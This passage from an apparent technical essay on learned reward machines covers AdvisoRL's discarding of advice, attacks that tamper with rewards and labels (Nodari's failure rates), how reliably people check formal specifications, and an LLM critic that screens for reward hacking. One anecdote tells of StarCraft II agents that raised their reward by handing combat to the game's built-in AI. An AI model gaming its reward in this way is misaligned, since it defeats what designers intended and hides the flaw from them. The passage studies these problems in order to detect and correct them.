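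In a second task, a taxi had to carry a passenger from A to B. Without advice, the learner settled on a two-state machine that predicted every reward correctly but did not record whether the taxi had visited A to collect the passenger. The agent reached the optimal reward only with advice that mentioned the visit to A.

Neider and colleagues report, without giving figures, that AdvisoRL "quickly eliminated" incorrect advice and still reached an optimal policy. They also prove that AdvisoRL converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough, even when the advice is incorrect. Advice therefore affects how fast the learner converges but not which rewards its final machine predicts on attainable sequences.

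Discarding advice that contradicts an observed reward is reassuring when the rewards are right and the advice may be wrong. AdvisoRL's experiments leave out the opposite case, in which the rewards are wrong and the same rule discards correct advice. In the office with the faulty sensor, the advice "no reward before coffee or mail" is what the designer wants. AdvisoRL removes this advice the first time an empty cup earns a reward of 1, because the reward contradicts it. The next machine it learns can then reward every office visit, which the advice had prevented.

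Several small pieces of advice would survive better than one large one. If a separate automaton requires that only entering the office can earn a reward, the empty cup does not contradict it, and AdvisoRL keeps it. But no advice of this kind helps with a sensor that ignores mail. Advice automata rule out positive rewards and never demand them, so a missing reward cannot conflict with them. (Neider and colleagues leave advice that demands rewards to future work.)

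AdvisoRL cannot keep both the advice and the stored trace, because no machine could fit both, but it could show the conflict to a person before removing anything. The advice is the system's only information about W, so a conflict with it may be the only sign of a faulty reward. The person would sometimes have to confirm that the advice was wrong, but a single trace such as "empty cup, office, reward 1" takes little time to judge.

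### Tampering with rewards or labels

An attacker can also falsify rewards. Suppose the attacker alters them during learning by a fixed rule that needs only a finite memory of past labels. The environment and the rule together then behave like a single reward machine, and JIRP's convergence theorem applies to that machine. If the rule needs more memory than the original task, JIRP adds states to represent the rule.

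Irregular tampering is easier to notice, because the solver can't find a machine that fits when the same labels receive conflicting rewards. Advice is more fragile, because AdvisoRL removes it if a sequence it rules out is falsely rewarded even once, and has no step that restores it.

Experiments on tampering have addressed a different situation. In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) studies agents that have finished training and use a fixed, correct reward machine as memory. The attacker changes the labels, so the machine enters the wrong state and the agent follows the wrong part of its policy. For example, if an attacker hides the label for coffee, an agent already carrying coffee keeps looking for something to fetch.

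Without interference, Nodari's agents succeeded in every test episode in three small worlds. When the attacker removed events at random from half the detector's outputs, the failure rates were about 12%, 59% and 0%. Replacing half the outputs with arbitrary events raised the rates to about 55%, 81% and 7%. In the most vulnerable world, more carefully chosen interference with less than 1% of the outputs caused failure in two thirds of episodes, but this result comes from a single trained agent.

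Nodari deliberately excludes attacks during training, so these figures do not show how quickly tampering could mislead a learner like JIRP. A learner that still received true rewards would detect some of the label attacks, because a delivery would earn a reward of 1 when its automaton predicted 0. It would then attribute the mismatch to the automaton, although the labels were wrong.

### Reading the learned automaton

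A person who knows what the designer wanted has the information that the loop lacks, and can also read the automaton. This is an advantage over a neural reward model, which might spread the mistake about empty cups over thousands of weights. In the learned automaton, the mistake is a single transition from v0 to v1 on the label e.

If the designer has written W down, a program can search for the shortest label sequence on which W and the learned machine differ, here e followed by o, and ask a person which reward is right. That person then has to judge one example instead of working through the whole machine.

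A correction to the automaton will not last if the sensor still rewards empty cups. The next delivery of an empty cup will contradict the corrected automaton, and the refinement loop will restore the flaw. The designer has to either repair the sensor and remove the false traces from the sample, or stop refining the automaton.

Finding the flaw also gets harder as the machine grows. The office in AdvisoRL's experiments has seven events, which can combine into 2⁷ = 128 labels, so a four-state machine has 512 entries, each with a reward and a next state. A diagram can omit entries that give zero reward and leave the state unchanged, but nothing makes the solver choose those values for labels that never occur.

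Even in the small office, a table can have many irrelevant entries. Coffee, mail, office and empty cup give 16 possible labels, but only five occur, since no two events share a cell. In a two-state machine, the other 11 labels account for 22 entries. The solver can fill each in four ways, so 4²², or about 18 trillion, tables behave identically in this world. One of them may give a reward for picking up coffee and mail in the same step. A reader could easily report that as a bug and overlook the entry for the empty cup.

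Neider and colleagues point out that infinitely many machines can be equivalent if their size is unlimited. A program could hide every entry that training has never used, which would remove most of the clutter. The hidden entries would need to be checked again before the agent moved to a new building.

Evidence on whether people find errors in formal task descriptions is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how quantities change over time. For each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win a simple game of capture the flag, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. They had instructions and practice questions, and earned more for correct answers.

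On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would be expected to score about 50%. Participants did much better on valid specifications than on flawed ones. When a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the specification as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

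The bias towards approval is especially a problem here because people read a learned automaton to find the entry that is wrong. However, the participants checked logical formulas, not automata, and most had little background in formal methods. A wrong arrow in a two-state diagram may be much easier to spot. Siu and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which students read the symbols of another formal language correctly 89% of the time but scored only 63% on incomplete operations. This suggests that people may recognise a single bad transition more easily than they can work out what a whole machine allows.

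There is little direct evidence either way. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines misunderstandings of a related logic and warns that a tool will apply a misunderstood property even if it doesn't describe the behaviour the user wanted.

Examples may help the designer more than a better notation. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that shows users behaviours that fit their formula, to compare with what they meant. Its authors found the tool useful for correcting their own formulas, even though they had backgrounds in logic. This was their experience, not a controlled test, but it supports showing the designer a sequence such as "empty cup, office" together with the reward the machine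 predicts.

A language model could do a first check. *ARM-FM* (2025) includes a prompt for a critic that reviews candidate reward machines for missing events, unnecessary states and reward sizes that would let an agent earn high reward for unintended behaviour (reward hacking). Like a human reader, such a critic needs the information that the cup should be full to recognise the empty-cup entry as a mistake.

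Some flaws do not appear in the automaton. Suppose the event detector reports "coffee" whenever the agent picks up a cup, and the office sensor makes the same mistake. The learned machine then rewards coffee followed by the office, exactly as the designer intended, so a careful reader would approve it even though the agent was delivering empty cups.

Watching the agent can reveal this kind of error. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Jakob Foerster recalls that rewards were rising in the *StarCraft II* benchmark and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. In the office, the designer would need to watch only one delivery and look inside the cup. That check covers only what the current policy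 does, so it could miss a flaw the agent has not yet exploited.
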